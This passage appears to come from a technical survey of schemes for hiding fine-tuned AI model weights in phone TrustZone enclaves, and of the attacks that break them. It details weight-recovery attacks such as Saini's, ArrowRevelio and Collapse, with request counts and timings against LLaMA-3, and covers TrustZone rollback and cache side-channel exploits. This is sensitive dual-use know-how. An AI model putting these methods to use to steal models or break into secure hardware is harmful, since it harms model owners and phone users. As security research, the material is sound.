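Suppose the attacker gives the enclave a list of a single 1 and two zeros, and the enclave sends out [5,11,15]. The two combinations are then −1 and 0. They would be 2 and 3 if the 1 were in first place, −1 and 0 if it were in second, and 0 and −1 if it were in third. The attacker can therefore tell that the shuffle moved the 1 to second place, without knowing how large the mask was.

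K stored vectors confine the noise to at most K dimensions. With K = 10 and lists of 14,336 numbers, 14,326 independent combinations of those numbers carry no noise. When the enclave's input is all zeros, its output is only noise, so the attacker can learn the noise directions from it. In simulations of the protocol, the attack always failed with fewer than K such samples and always succeeded once it had K. An attacker who does not know K can find it, because samples stop adding new directions once there are K.

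For LLaMA-3 8B, recovering one layer's secret order took 14,346 requests and about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, recovering one layer's order took about 101 minutes. The attacker uses each recovered layer to start on the next, so the 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours at that rate. The rebuilt model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave.

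Storing more vectors only delays the attacker, because the attack time grows in proportion to K, the number of vectors stored. An enclave with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 per layer, and beyond about 3,200 vectors, they would take up more memory than the weight matrix. Using a random subset of the vectors for each mask doesn't help, since every mask still lies in the same K-dimensional space.

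The attack requires feeding the enclave made-up activations, which an honest-but-curious attacker would not do. An enclave that checked the GPU's earlier work could reject them. But TransLinkGuard runs attention and the first feed-forward matrix on the GPU, and its paper describes no such check.

### Recognising SOTER's test inputs

SOTER and TSQP check the GPU's work with tests that are all mixtures of the same ten stored inputs. The tests therefore lie in a ten-dimensional space, and an attacker who learns that space can tell the tests from real data.

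With only one stored input, all the tests would lie on a single line. A test and a real activation recorded from one run would define a plane containing that line. A second run with a different real activation would define another plane containing the same line. The two planes would meet only along the line, so an attacker could find it by intersecting them. Saini and colleagues do the same in higher dimensions, with at least ten runs in each of two sets.

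The attacker only has to watch during this stage. Afterwards, the GPU can return correct results for every test and false ones for everything else without the enclave detecting it.

Saini and colleagues simulated the activations as random draws from a normal distribution. Activations in a real network may share directions across inputs, which would make the tests harder to isolate, so the method may work less well on a real network than in the simulation.

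Slalom's integrity check also reuses a secret, the random list s in Freivalds' test, and Tramèr and Boneh show that reusing it is safe, even across layers. Slalom never sends s outside the enclave, whereas SOTER repeatedly sends mixtures of its secret inputs to the GPU.

### Finding ArrowCloak's shared direction

ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of the same secret vector, v, to each column of the weight matrix. The mask is therefore a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of v, and shuffling the columns does not change this. ArrowRevelio, the attack by Liu and colleagues, finds v and removes it.

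In three dimensions, suppose v points straight up. Adding a multiple of v to a column changes its height but not its shadow on the floor. Scaling the column lengthens or shortens the shadow without changing its direction.

For example, fine-tuning might change the public column [3,4,1] to [3.1,3.9,1.2]. If the company doubles this and adds 30 to the height (the third number), the GPU holds [6.2,7.8,32.4]. That column's cosine similarity is 0.48 to the correct public column and 0.50 to another, [4,−3,3], so ArrowMatch would choose the wrong one. Without the heights, the similarities are 0.9996 and 0.03, and the correct match is obvious.

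The attacker can also estimate the scale from the shadows, which gives 1.99. Dividing [6.2,7.8] by this gives [3.11,3.92], close to the private values. The attacker cannot recover the private height because they cannot tell how much of 32.4 came from the mask. The attack in effect uses the public height, 1, instead of the true value, 1.2. In BERT-Base, the attacker loses one dimension out of 768 this way.

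The attacker first has to find v, which ArrowCloak makes easy. Because v is a sum of multiples of all the columns, it is much longer than any one of them. It is about 68 times as long as a single column when the multipliers range from 0 to 4, as in the released program, and the matrix has 768 columns of similar length pointing in unrelated directions. A mask this large hides each column's direction but stands out in the matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a table of numbers, found the direction of v to within 0.032 degrees in every layer of three models. According to the paper's analysis, v should stand out more clearly in wider matrices, so larger models should be no safer.

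Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task. Four of them have a measure of accuracy:

| Model and task | Columns matched correctly | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Same output as victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
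| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The accuracies for the polyp task measure how much the model's outline overlaps the correct one. The other two tests used versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, fine-tuned to draw jewellery and emoji. The attack matched essentially all of these models' columns. In the emoji examples, the copies kept the main subject of each picture but differed in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

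ArrowRevelio used no queries or labelled examples and took 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base, but it needs the exact public model that the company fine-tuned. When it used a GPT-2 with the same architecture that had been pre-trained separately, it matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy on SST-2 fell to 51.83%, barely better than guessing. However, an attacker can identify the right public model among several candidates without querying the app, because only the right one produces a clear best match for most columns.

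### Why the Learning with Errors argument fails

Wang, Dong and colleagues had defended ArrowCloak by comparing it to Learning with Errors (LWE), in which noise E hides a secret S:

B = AS + E

Their argument runs in the wrong direction, and Liu and colleagues identify two further faults that would remain even if someone reversed it.

One is an arithmetic mistake. LWE uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so ArrowCloak's designers multiply each matrix by the same large number and round it, which breaks the equation. For example, 0.5 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2, but multiplying each number by 10 gives 5 on the left and 6 × 5 + 2 = 32 on the right, because the product grows by a factor of 100 and everything else by a factor of 10. Wrapping the numbers around does not correct the mismatch, and the designers give no step that would. Security also depends on the wrap-around, because without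 it ordinary least-squares fitting can find the secret under mild conditions, according to a 2018 result that Liu and colleagues cite.

The other fault is that ArrowCloak's A and its noise, E, both depend on the private weights. A is the disguised weights, and E is the difference between the public and private weights. In LWE, every possible A is equally likely, and the noise is independent of A. ArrowCloak's designers checked only the distribution of E by itself.

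Real models often fail even that check. After rounding, the differences followed a bell curve in all 73 protected layers of BERT-Base, but in only one of 48 layers of the CIFAR-100 model and in none of the 256 layers of the two image generators. Passing the check doesn't protect a model, since ArrowRevelio matched every column of BERT-Base. Liu and colleagues built an artificial victim by adding noise drawn from a bell curve to public weights, and matched 99.91% of its columns.

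Chiang and others had separately criticised the LWE argument in *MOSAIC*, a preprint posted in July 2026. They did not present a way to recover the weights, and a faulty proof does not by itself make a scheme breakable.

### Using more mask directions

A natural repair is to use r secret directions instead of one, so that the attacker has to discard r dimensions of every column. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base with SST-2:

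| Mask directions (r) | Columns matched correctly | Same answer as victim | Enclave arithmetic, relative to running the layers there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Even with 512 mask directions, the attacker could still tell where almost every column belonged, because the mask leaves 256 dimensions of each column untouched. But two-thirds of each recovered column came from the public model, and the copy's 48.05% agreement was no better than guessing.

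By that point, removing the mask takes as much arithmetic as running the protected layers in the enclave, so sending them out of the enclave gains nothing. Smaller values of r need less arithmetic but leak more. They may also protect less than they appear to in the table, because Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their copies. A thief with a few hundred labelled reviews could improve the 74% copy by fine-tuning it.

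### Four kinds of disguise in one formula

Designers could instead try stacking several disguises on top of one another. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that for the most common kinds this produces nothing new. However many times a designer applies them, and in whatever order, the result has the form

(W + S + L) D P

where W is the private weight matrix. The other four terms are:

| Term | Effect on the weights | Schemes that use it |
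|---|---|---|
| S, a sparse mask (not the LWE secret) | Changes or removes a few individual weights | *NNSplitter*, Magnitude |
| L, a low-rank mask | Adds mixtures of a few secret directions to every column | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| D, a scaling | Multiplies each column by its own factor | SOTER, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
| P, a shuffle | Changes the order of the columns | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

TransLinkGuard also shuffles rows, but the same algebra applies if the matrix is turned on its side.

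The proof consists of simple rules for merging and reordering the steps. Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. A mask added after a scaling can move in front of it if its size changes to compensate. For a single weight w, adding 3, doubling and then adding 4 is the same as adding 5 and then doubling:

(w + 3) × 2 + 4 = (w + 5) × 2

Two low-rank masks also add up to one low-rank mask, though it may have a higher rank than either. Stacking disguises can therefore make S or L larger, which gives the enclave more to undo, but it cannot create a fifth kind of protection.

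None of the four terms hides the directions of the columns. D and P leave them unchanged, and ArrowMatch exploits this. S alters so few entries that a column's direction barely changes; *NNSplitter*, for instance, changes about 0.002% of the weights. L can change a column's direction a lot, but only by moving the column within a secret r-dimensional subspace. With r = 2 and columns of 768 numbers, the mask leaves 766 dimensions unchanged.

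The formula does not cover GroupCover, because GroupCover mixes columns with one another. Zhou and colleagues also treat ShadowNet separately because it exposes part of its mask to the GPU.

### Why new keys help the attacker

LoRO and ArrowCloak are among the designs that replace their keys from time to time. The attack by Zhou and colleagues, Collapse, takes advantage of the replacements. Each refresh changes L, D and P but leaves W as it was, so the attacker collects several versions of the form

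(W + S + L_t) D_t P_t

where t numbers the versions. What the versions have in common comes from the weights, and what changes between them comes from the disguise.

In the three-dimensional example, a mask that points straight up prevents the attacker from recovering a column's private height. If the next key's mask points east, it hides only the east–west position, and the height becomes visible. An attacker who has both versions can therefore recover both coordinates.

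Each version shuffles its columns differently, so the attacker first has to work out which columns correspond. Collapse does this by counting independent directions. Suppose it takes 32 columns from each of two versions, with r = 2. If both groups come from the same 32 original columns, they contain 32 directions from the weights and two from each mask, or 36 in total. If one column differs, the total is 37. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can match the whole matrix without a public model.

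Collapse then requires four matched versions, used in two pairs. Within each pair, the attacker compares two separate sets of columns to find the directions they share, which belong to the masks. Saini's group used a similar comparison to isolate SOTER's tests. When the attacker removes the shared directions, each pair loses 2r dimensions, but the two pairs lose different ones, so together they cover the entire column.

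As designed, this step needs 6r independent directions out of 768. That is only 12 when r = 2, but all 768 when r = 128. A company could therefore block the step with a large enough mask, but the enclave would then have to do at least a quarter of the protected layers' arithmetic.

The last stage does use the public base model. The attacker puts the columns in their original order and estimates their scale, as in ArrowMatch. The attacker also treats the weights that differ most from their public values as probably altered by S, and resets them to those values. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the copy on labelled data equal to at most 1% of the training set.

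In the main tests, S stayed the same in every version. Zhou and colleagues outline a method for cases where S also changes, which repeats the counts on small groups of rows to find the altered entries, but they report no experiments with it.

### What Collapse recovered

Zhou and colleagues tested BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models on ten combinations of model and task. These are the average accuracies of the thief's copy:

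| Protection | Training from the disguised weights as they are | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| *NNSplitter* | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four terms combined | 39.69% | 89.97% |

The thief got 91.11% with an unshielded model and 62.51% with a fully shielded one, a ratio of 1.46. With Collapse, the ratio to the fully shielded baseline averaged 1.45, and using all four terms together lowered it only to 1.44.

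As in earlier tests, the fully shielded baseline looks too low, which weakens these ratios as evidence. The smaller Qwen model scored 51.17% on SST-2, barely better than guessing, after fine-tuning on hundreds of labelled reviews. The small gap between Collapse and the unshielded model is stronger evidence, as are the measurements of the individual steps. Over three runs on BERT-Base, the attack matched every column across versions and returned each to its original place. It also found more than 99% of the weights that S had altered.

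The main accuracy results come from a single run of each experiment, so differences of a point or less between schemes mean little. The largest model tested had 1.54 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as LLaMA-3 8B. Zhou and colleagues applied each scheme's weight disguise by itself and did not attack complete systems running on phones.

### What would stop each attack

The three attacks have different requirements, so a change that blocks one may do nothing against another. The table is based on those requirements, and none of the three groups tested all the changes it lists.

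| Change to the design | Saini's attack on stored noise | ArrowRevelio | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use each activation mask only once | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Reject made-up activations | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Never replace the key | No effect | No effect | Takes away the versions it compares |
| Start from a private base model | No effect | Stops it | Stops the last stage |

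Replacing the key more often would do little to stop Saini's attack. A shuffle leaves the weights' values unchanged, so an attacker could match the rows of the old and new matrices and reuse what they had already learned. Never replacing the key would leave Collapse without its extra versions, but ArrowRevelio works with only one.

A company that fine-tunes a public model cannot use the option in the last row of the table, and none of the other options stops ArrowRevelio. It would need a disguise that mixes the columns of the weight matrix together.

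## Designs that mix weights more thoroughly, 2024–2026

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all depend on each disguised column coming from a single original column. Several designs published since 2024 instead make each disguised column a mixture of several originals, which the enclave then has to separate. If a secret n-by-n matrix mixes all n columns of a layer, separating them takes n² multiplications per token, as many as running the layer itself. Designers have therefore mixed only a few columns at a time, or left the mixture in place from layer to layer and had the enclave undo it only at the end.

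### Mixing columns in groups

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GroupCover*, divide a layer's columns into groups and mix each group with a small secret matrix. Take W = [[1,2],[3,4]] and x = [1,1] again, with both columns in one group. If the secret matrix is M = [[1,1],[1,2]], the GPU holds

WM = [[3,5],[7,11]]

Neither column is a multiple of an original column. The GPU returns [10,16], and the enclave multiplies this by the inverse of M, [[2,−1],[−1,1]], to recover [4,6]. With groups of k columns, recovery takes k multiplications per output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, groups of 16 would need 65,536 multiplications, compared with 4,096 for simple scaling and 16.8 million for the layer itself.

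*GroupCover* reports 19% overhead compared with an unprotected model, and resistance to theft close to that of full shielding. In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) describe GroupCover's overhead as high and a challenge for practical deployment.

The security result comes from experiments. Zhou and colleagues point out that GroupCover chooses its groups by the distances between weight vectors, not at random. Fine-tuning changes those distances very little, so an attacker with the public base model might guess the groups.

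If the attacker guesses correctly, they can substitute the public columns for the private ones. A group of 16 columns with 4,096 entries each then gives 65,536 equations for the 256 unknown numbers in M. Least-squares fitting could estimate M from these, unless another part of the disguise prevented it.

### Mixing rows as well as columns

Zhou and colleagues also propose a replacement for the disguises that Collapse broke. The GPU receives

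M_X⁻¹ (W + S + L) M_W

where S and L are the sparse and low-rank masks from before, M_W mixes columns and M_X⁻¹ mixes rows. Each mixing matrix is a sum of a few shuffled scalings. The experiments use two, so each disguised column combines two others. The enclave mixes the activations with M_X before sending them out, and the row mixing cancels:

(x M_X) (M_X⁻¹ (W + S + L) M_W) M_W⁻¹ = x(W + S + L)

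It then subtracts xS and xL. In the small example, without the masks and with the same M on both sides, the GPU holds [[−1,−1],[4,6]], receives [2,3] and returns [10,16]. The enclave converts this to [4,6] as before.

Undoing the mixture takes little computation only if the inverse of the mixing matrix M is also mostly zeros. If M and its inverse each have two nonzero entries per column, the columns have to be mixed in fixed pairs. If the columns are mixed in a longer chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on back to the first, the inverse has no zeros.

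Mixing columns in pairs would be weak protection by itself. Fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions, and unrelated columns are almost at right angles. An equal mixture of two columns of similar length would be about 45 degrees from each and much further from the rest, so the attacker could look for the two best matches instead of one.

Mixing the rows prevents this comparison because the entries of a disguised column no longer line up with those of a public column. It also defeats the first step of Collapse, which matches columns across versions by counting independent directions. In the earlier example, with 32 columns from each version, the count was 36 when the columns matched. If each version has its own row mixing, the same original columns point in unrelated directions in the two versions, so the count will normally be 64 whether or not the columns correspond.

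Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse against the new scheme on nine combinations of model and task. The thief's copy averaged 62.23% accuracy, or 1.00 times the fully shielded baseline. Against the best earlier disguise, it averaged 89.67%, or 1.46 times the baseline. The ratios for the new scheme ranged from 0.78 to 1.31. Where the ratio is below 1.00, a thief would do better to ignore the stolen weights and train the public model. Counting those cases as 1.00 raises the average to 1.06. The highest ratio came from the smaller Qwen model on SST-2, where the baseline was implausibly low.

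The attack was the original Collapse, not adapted to the new mixing. Zhou and colleagues do not claim universal security, and they leave attacks on M_X and M_W to future work. Their theorem shows that any combination of the old and new steps can be rewritten in the form above, but not that recovering W is hard, so it gives no guarantee for repeated use, known public weights or chosen inputs.

Known inputs look like a promising starting point for an attack. The phone's owner can enter a text and run the same text through the public model to estimate the early layers' activations x. The GPU receives xM_X for that text, and each entry combines only two activations. With enough texts under one key, ordinary regression might recover M_X. A fresh activation mask would make this harder but would bring back the work of preparing masks.

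The new scheme took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT-Base on 768 tokens, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. It spent 73 milliseconds longer disguising data, but transfers between the enclave and the GPU took 78 milliseconds less. Because the lead came mainly from those transfers, it does not show that the scheme itself is faster. The prototype's GPU work took only 5 milliseconds. At 903 milliseconds for each block, all 12 would take nearly 11 seconds, although the enclave side was written in Python and a better program could be much faster.

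### Mixing in several rounds

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) mixes a language model's weights in several rounds. Each round divides the weights into blocks and applies a reflection, called a Householder matrix, to each block. Shuffling between rounds puts the weights into new blocks. With blocks of four columns, for example, three rounds could spread one column across as many as 64 columns.

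A Householder matrix has the form

H = I − 2uuᵀ

where I leaves a list unchanged and u is a list of length 1. To apply it, the enclave calculates one dot product with u and subtracts a multiple of u, which takes about two multiplications per number. Applying the same reflection again undoes it.

SLIM also lets the transformed activations pass through several layers before they return to the enclave. Its designers report that it runs up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier obfuscation schemes. They base their security claims on evaluations.

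Reflections and shuffles don't change lengths or angles, so a matrix keeps its singular values unless another step alters them. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its main directions. An attacker could compare them with those of public models to identify the base model and the layer, but recovering the weights would be much harder.

### Keeping the whole network disguised

*Amulet* mixes rows and columns with full random matrices and leaves the mixture in place through the whole network. For layer i, the GPU holds

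W̃(i) = Q(i−1)⁻¹ W(i) Q(i)

and receives activations in the form P X Q(i−1). Multiplying the two gives P X W(i) Q(i), which is already in the right form for the next layer. The enclave takes part only twice per forward pass, to disguise the input and to turn the final output into a label.

ReLU interrupts this because it does not work on mixed activations. It does work on shuffled ones, so Amulet replaces the mixing with a shuffle, applies ReLU on the GPU and restores the mixing afterwards. To hide the values in between, it multiplies every activation by each of several positive random numbers and shuffles all the products together. The GPU makes the change using two matrices that the enclave prepares for each run:

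M₁ = π₃(π₁P⁻¹ ⊗ R₁)

M₂ = (Q⁻¹π₂ ⊗ R₃)π₄

Each π is a random shuffle, and R₁ and R₃ hold positive random numbers. The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix.

Amulet assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave and can run the model on any inputs, any number of times. According to its theorems, what this attacker sees has zero mutual information with the weights, meaning that it makes no possible set of weights more or less likely. If this holds, Amulet would be as secure as full shielding, even when the attacker runs the model repeatedly, chooses the inputs and knows the public weights.

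The proofs do not establish this. Their argument is that for any disguised matrix and any candidate W, some choice of secret matrices connects the two. As with ShadowNet, this would show that many originals are possible, not that they are equally likely. The ReLU step also contradicts the theorem that covers it, because multiplying by positive numbers preserves signs and so lets the attacker learn what share of the activations is negative.

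M₂ leaks much more, and the theorem lists it among the things the attacker sees. Each of its columns is the Kronecker product of one column of Q⁻¹ and one column of R₃. If these are [2,5] and [0.3,0.6], the result is

[0.6, 1.2, 1.5, 3.0]

The first and third numbers are in the ratio 2 to 5, as are the second and fourth. An attacker can therefore determine the direction of every column of Q⁻¹ from a single run, leaving only the columns' order and lengths unknown.

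That would be enough to remove the mixing from any weight matrix between two ReLU steps. The neurons in the recovered layers would be reordered and rescaled, but a ReLU network computes the same function if the next layer's weights change to match. The attacker would have a working copy of those layers without needing a public model.

This conclusion follows from the published formulas and has not been tested here on the Amulet program. An attacker would also have to deal with the first and last layers, whose outer transformations stay in the enclave. Amulet's evaluation compares the distributions of original and disguised weights but includes no model-stealing experiment.

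Amulet's designers timed it on 12 networks, using a laptop with SGX and an Nvidia RTX 2070 graphics card. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the unprotected models on the GPU, but it ran the smaller networks 8 to 9 times as fast as the enclave did alone. Those times exclude preparing new masks for each run, which the enclave does while the device is idle. This preparation took 0.006 seconds for ResNet-18 and about 0.7 seconds for BERT and the smallest GPT-2.

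The language models classified film reviews, which takes one forward pass per review. Generating text takes a pass for every token, so the masks could become a bottleneck. Amulet also needs more ordinary memory. ResNet-152 grew from 223 MB to 677 MB, mostly because of the extra matrices for ReLU.

### Filters with a shared mask

Zheng and colleagues return to image classifiers and an approach similar to ShadowNet's. Their scheme, ConvShatter, subtracts a secret mixture of random filters from every real filter. It sends the random filters to the GPU along with decoys, and shuffles both the filters and their input channels. After each convolutional layer, the enclave adds the mixture's contribution back.

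To save computation, the scheme subtracts the same mixture from every filter in a layer, which leaves the differences between filters exposed. If the filters are [1,3] and [2,4] and the mixture is [1,5], the GPU holds [0,−2] and [1,−1]. The second minus the first is [1,1], the same as in the originals. An attacker who had removed the decoys and restored the channel order could recover every filter except for one offset common to the whole layer, and could estimate that offset from the public base model. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the shared mixture is a low-rank mask with r = 1.

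Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the scheme, has the public model and holds up to 10% of the training data. They define a security goal and argue mainly from experiments that the scheme meets it, reporting that the stolen model does no better than random guessing. As with Phantom, a score this low suggests that the attack was weak.

How the scheme handles repeated use is also unclear. One procedure prepares the result for a single stored activation mask, while another draws a new mask for each input without calculating a new result. Reusing the stored mask would be risky, as Saini and colleagues showed for other designs. The abstract gives a 16% reduction in overhead, but the number still has a drafting note beside it to add the concrete value.

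### Adding noise to a low-rank mask

Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026), in *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, calculate how much a low-rank mask can hide from an observer who has unlimited computing power but follows the protocol. They assume random matrices in which every value is equally likely, arithmetic that wraps around, and new masks for each multiplication. If the entries are all 0 or 1, a mask of rank 10 keeps the observer's chance of guessing any one entry correctly below 50.05%. By their measure, no other mask of the same rank can do much better, even with secret mixing on both sides.

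Trained weights do not meet the first assumption. Cohen and colleagues show that when every mask of rank r or less is equally likely, an observer who sees the masked matrix can rule out some originals, but the relative likelihood of the others stays the same. If only one plausible original remains, the observer can identify it. A public base model makes originals close to it far more plausible than the rest, so the 50.05% limit does not apply to fine-tuned weights.

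MOSAIC, the July 2026 design by Chiang and others, adds random noise as well. In simplified form, the GPU receives

W + ABᵀ + E

where ABᵀ is a low-rank mask and E is the noise. The trusted side can cheaply remove the effect of ABᵀ but not of E, so its results are approximate. In return, the mask no longer leaves most dimensions of each column untouched.

According to a summary on a link-sharing site run by zkSecurity, MOSAIC's security relies on Learning with Errors and a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise. In ArrowCloak's security argument, the difference between public and private weights served as the noise, whereas MOSAIC generates its own. If nobody can efficiently tell the combined mask from random numbers, the mask should protect even weights close to those of a known public model. This computational guarantee would depend on the noise, the arithmetic and any reuse of masks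 matching the conditions of the underlying problem.

MOSAIC needs far more hardware than a phone has. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran MOSAIC's code on one trusted and three untrusted Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs. The masked weights took up about 290 GB. Generating each token took 479 milliseconds on the untrusted GPUs and 43 on the trusted side.

According to the zkSecurity summary, MOSAIC matches ordinary 16-bit accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A reader objected in a comment there that one benchmark does not show how the errors build up over long outputs.

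### Costs and proofs compared

The designers used different hardware and baselines, so the speeds below are not directly comparable. The last column gives the basis for each design's security claim.

| Design | Enclave calls | Reported cost | Models tested | Basis for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GroupCover* | Increase with the number of layers | 19% over an unprotected model | Convolutional networks | Experiments |
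| Zhou and colleagues' extended scheme | Several per block | 903 ms per BERT block | BERT, ViT and Qwen2.5, up to 1.54 billion parameters | Experiments with unadapted Collapse; the theorem covers only the scheme's general form |
| *SLIM* | Fewer than in earlier schemes | Up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier schemes | Large language models | Experiments |
| *Amulet* | Two per forward pass | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected GPU time | 12 networks, including ResNet-152 and GPT-2 XL | Claimed proof of zero leakage, contradicted by its ReLU step |
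| *MirageNet* | One or more per convolutional layer | No reliable figure | Convolutional networks | Stated goal and experiments |
| MOSAIC | Around the linear layers, on a trusted GPU | 479 ms untrusted and 43 ms trusted per token | Language models of about 70 billion parameters | Assumed hardness of noisy linear problems |

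## When the enclave itself leaks

Every design described so far relies on the attacker learning nothing from inside the enclave, and most of the papers exclude side channels from their threat models. Researchers have long documented failures of this assumption in TrustZone, including programming errors in the secure world, flawed old programs that phones still accept, and secrets that leak through shared hardware.

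### Flaws in secure-world software

A company's trusted application shares the secure world with an operating system, the secure monitor and other trusted applications, such as those that handle payments and fingerprints. Beniamini (2017), of Google's Project Zero, examined the two main secure-world operating systems on Android phones, Qualcomm's QSEE and Trustonic's Kinibi, and found that their security lagged behind that of modern operating systems.

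Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Prevailing Security Vulnerabilities in TrustZone-assisted TEE Systems*, collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018. Of these, 124 came from CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and had severity scores:

| System | Flaws in CVE | Critical | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | 92 | 52 | 19 |
| Nvidia | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Trustonic | 5 | 1 | 0 |
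| Huawei | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| OP-TEE | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other TrustZone flaws | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Linux, for comparison | 1,647 | 242 | 254 |

About 65% of the TrustZone flaws were critical or severe, compared with 30% for Linux. The difference comes entirely from Qualcomm, and without Qualcomm's flaws the TrustZone share falls to 28%. Cerdeira and colleagues warn that Qualcomm may just have reported its flaws more diligently. OP-TEE's low count is also misleading, because the researchers found another 36 security bugs in its source code and change history.

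About two-thirds of the programming errors they classified were failures to check data properly. Trusted applications had 62 of these errors and the secure operating systems had 52. None of the five systems fully used address randomisation, a standard defence that makes such errors harder to exploit.

An attacker who takes over one trusted application can sometimes use a second flaw to take over the secure operating system, which can read every other application's memory. A company that hides weights in TrustZone therefore depends on the security of code it did not write. The Samsung Galaxy S7 that Cerdeira and colleagues examined had 36 trusted applications.

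In *Building Trust for Smart Connected Devices*, Koutroumpouchos, Ntantogian and Xenakis (2021) blamed TrustZone's vulnerabilities on closed-source code, missing protections, hardware shared between the secure and normal worlds, and a lack of tools for auditing trusted applications. Later researchers built such tools and found more flaws.

*GlobalConfusion* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) traced one group of flaws to GlobalPlatform, the standard interface through which many trusted applications receive requests. A request can contain plain numbers or references to blocks of memory, and the standard leaves each programmer to check which has arrived. If the programmer forgets, the application may treat a number chosen by the attacker as a memory address. The attacker can then usually read and change the application's memory, which in a partial shielding design holds the secret weights or keys.

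Busch and colleagues checked 14,777 trusted applications from five vendors. They found 14 new critical flaws of this kind, 9 already public, and 10 that vendors had fixed without announcing them. They proposed making the check compulsory and showed that this worked in OP-TEE.

In *TÄMU*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 30 trusted applications from phone makers by running them on an ordinary computer, which let them try large numbers of automatically generated inputs. They found 17 previously unknown flaws in 11 of the applications.

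A company can also introduce flaws through its own trusted application. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (2025) examined 241 open-source projects for SGX and TrustZone, 12% of which protected AI models. About a quarter of all the projects contained insecure code, such as passwords or keys written into the program, or secrets left in log files.

*MATEE* (2026) describes another class of flaws, in which the secure world fails to keep its client applications apart, so one app may be able to take over another's session or read its stored data. This matters most when the attacker is a malicious app with limited privileges, since an owner who controls Android can already impersonate any app on the phone. The paper proposes using a feature of Arm processors to sign each session identifier together with the identity of the app that opened the session.

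### Old trusted applications that phones still accept

Fixing a trusted application does not necessarily protect the phone, because the old version still has a valid signature. The phone will load that version unless the secure world records the oldest version it should accept. Without that record, an attacker who controls Android can supply the old version and use its known flaw. Cerdeira and colleagues cite a demonstration of this attack on Qualcomm and Trustonic systems with Widevine, Google's copy-protection program.

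In 2024, Busch, Mao and Payer, in *Spill the TeA*, measured how common the problem was. They extracted 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 versions of the system software for 51 phone models. The phones came from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together sold more than 65% of Android phones. The researchers then looked for 37 publicly known flaws. On 29 models, the latest software would still accept at least one flawed version:

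| Secure-world system | Phone models examined | Models that accept a version with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| QSEE (Qualcomm) | 18 | 4 |
| Kinibi (Trustonic) | 15 | 15 |
| TEEGRIS (Samsung) | 10 | 6 |
| BeanPod (Beanpodtech) | 8 | 4 |

The low figure for QSEE is weak evidence that it is safe, because the researchers found no application with a known flaw on the 12 QSEE phones not made by Samsung, and so had nothing to test on them. BeanPod's application format has no version counter, so phones running BeanPod cannot use a version number to reject an old application.

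Only Samsung used version counters to block old applications. When it did so for a known flaw, the block came an average of 99 days after the flaw became public. Samsung told the researchers that models released after the Galaxy S22 have this protection, but that it could not add the protection to the older phones they had reported.

Google removed the problem from its phones, starting with the Pixel 6, by including all trusted applications in the system software and loading no others. This also stops outside companies from installing trusted applications for their own models, so a developer would need Google's cooperation to use partial shielding on these phones.

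The problem persisted in 2025. In *Not To Be Trusted*, a talk at that year's Chaos Communication Congress, 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp described how they took over a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi Note 11. They used an old, flawed version of a trusted application, which the phone still accepted even though Xiaomi had fixed the flaw. A second flaw, in BeanPod itself, then gave them the highest level of privilege in the secure world. An attacker with that control can read the shielded weights whether the designer shields part of the network or all of it.

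### Shared caches and unencrypted memory

Some attacks need no programming error in the secure world. TrustZone prevents the normal world from reading secure data in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. But data from either world can displace the other's. An attacker can fill part of the cache with their own data, let the secure world run, and then time reading that data again. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the secure world used.

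Cerdeira and colleagues list experiments in which researchers used the cache to recover 128-bit encryption keys from secure-world programs on a Raspberry Pi 2 and a Freescale development board. Another group recovered a 256-bit private key from Qualcomm's key store on an LG Nexus 5X. That attack used the branch predictor, a circuit shared by both worlds that predicts the next instruction.

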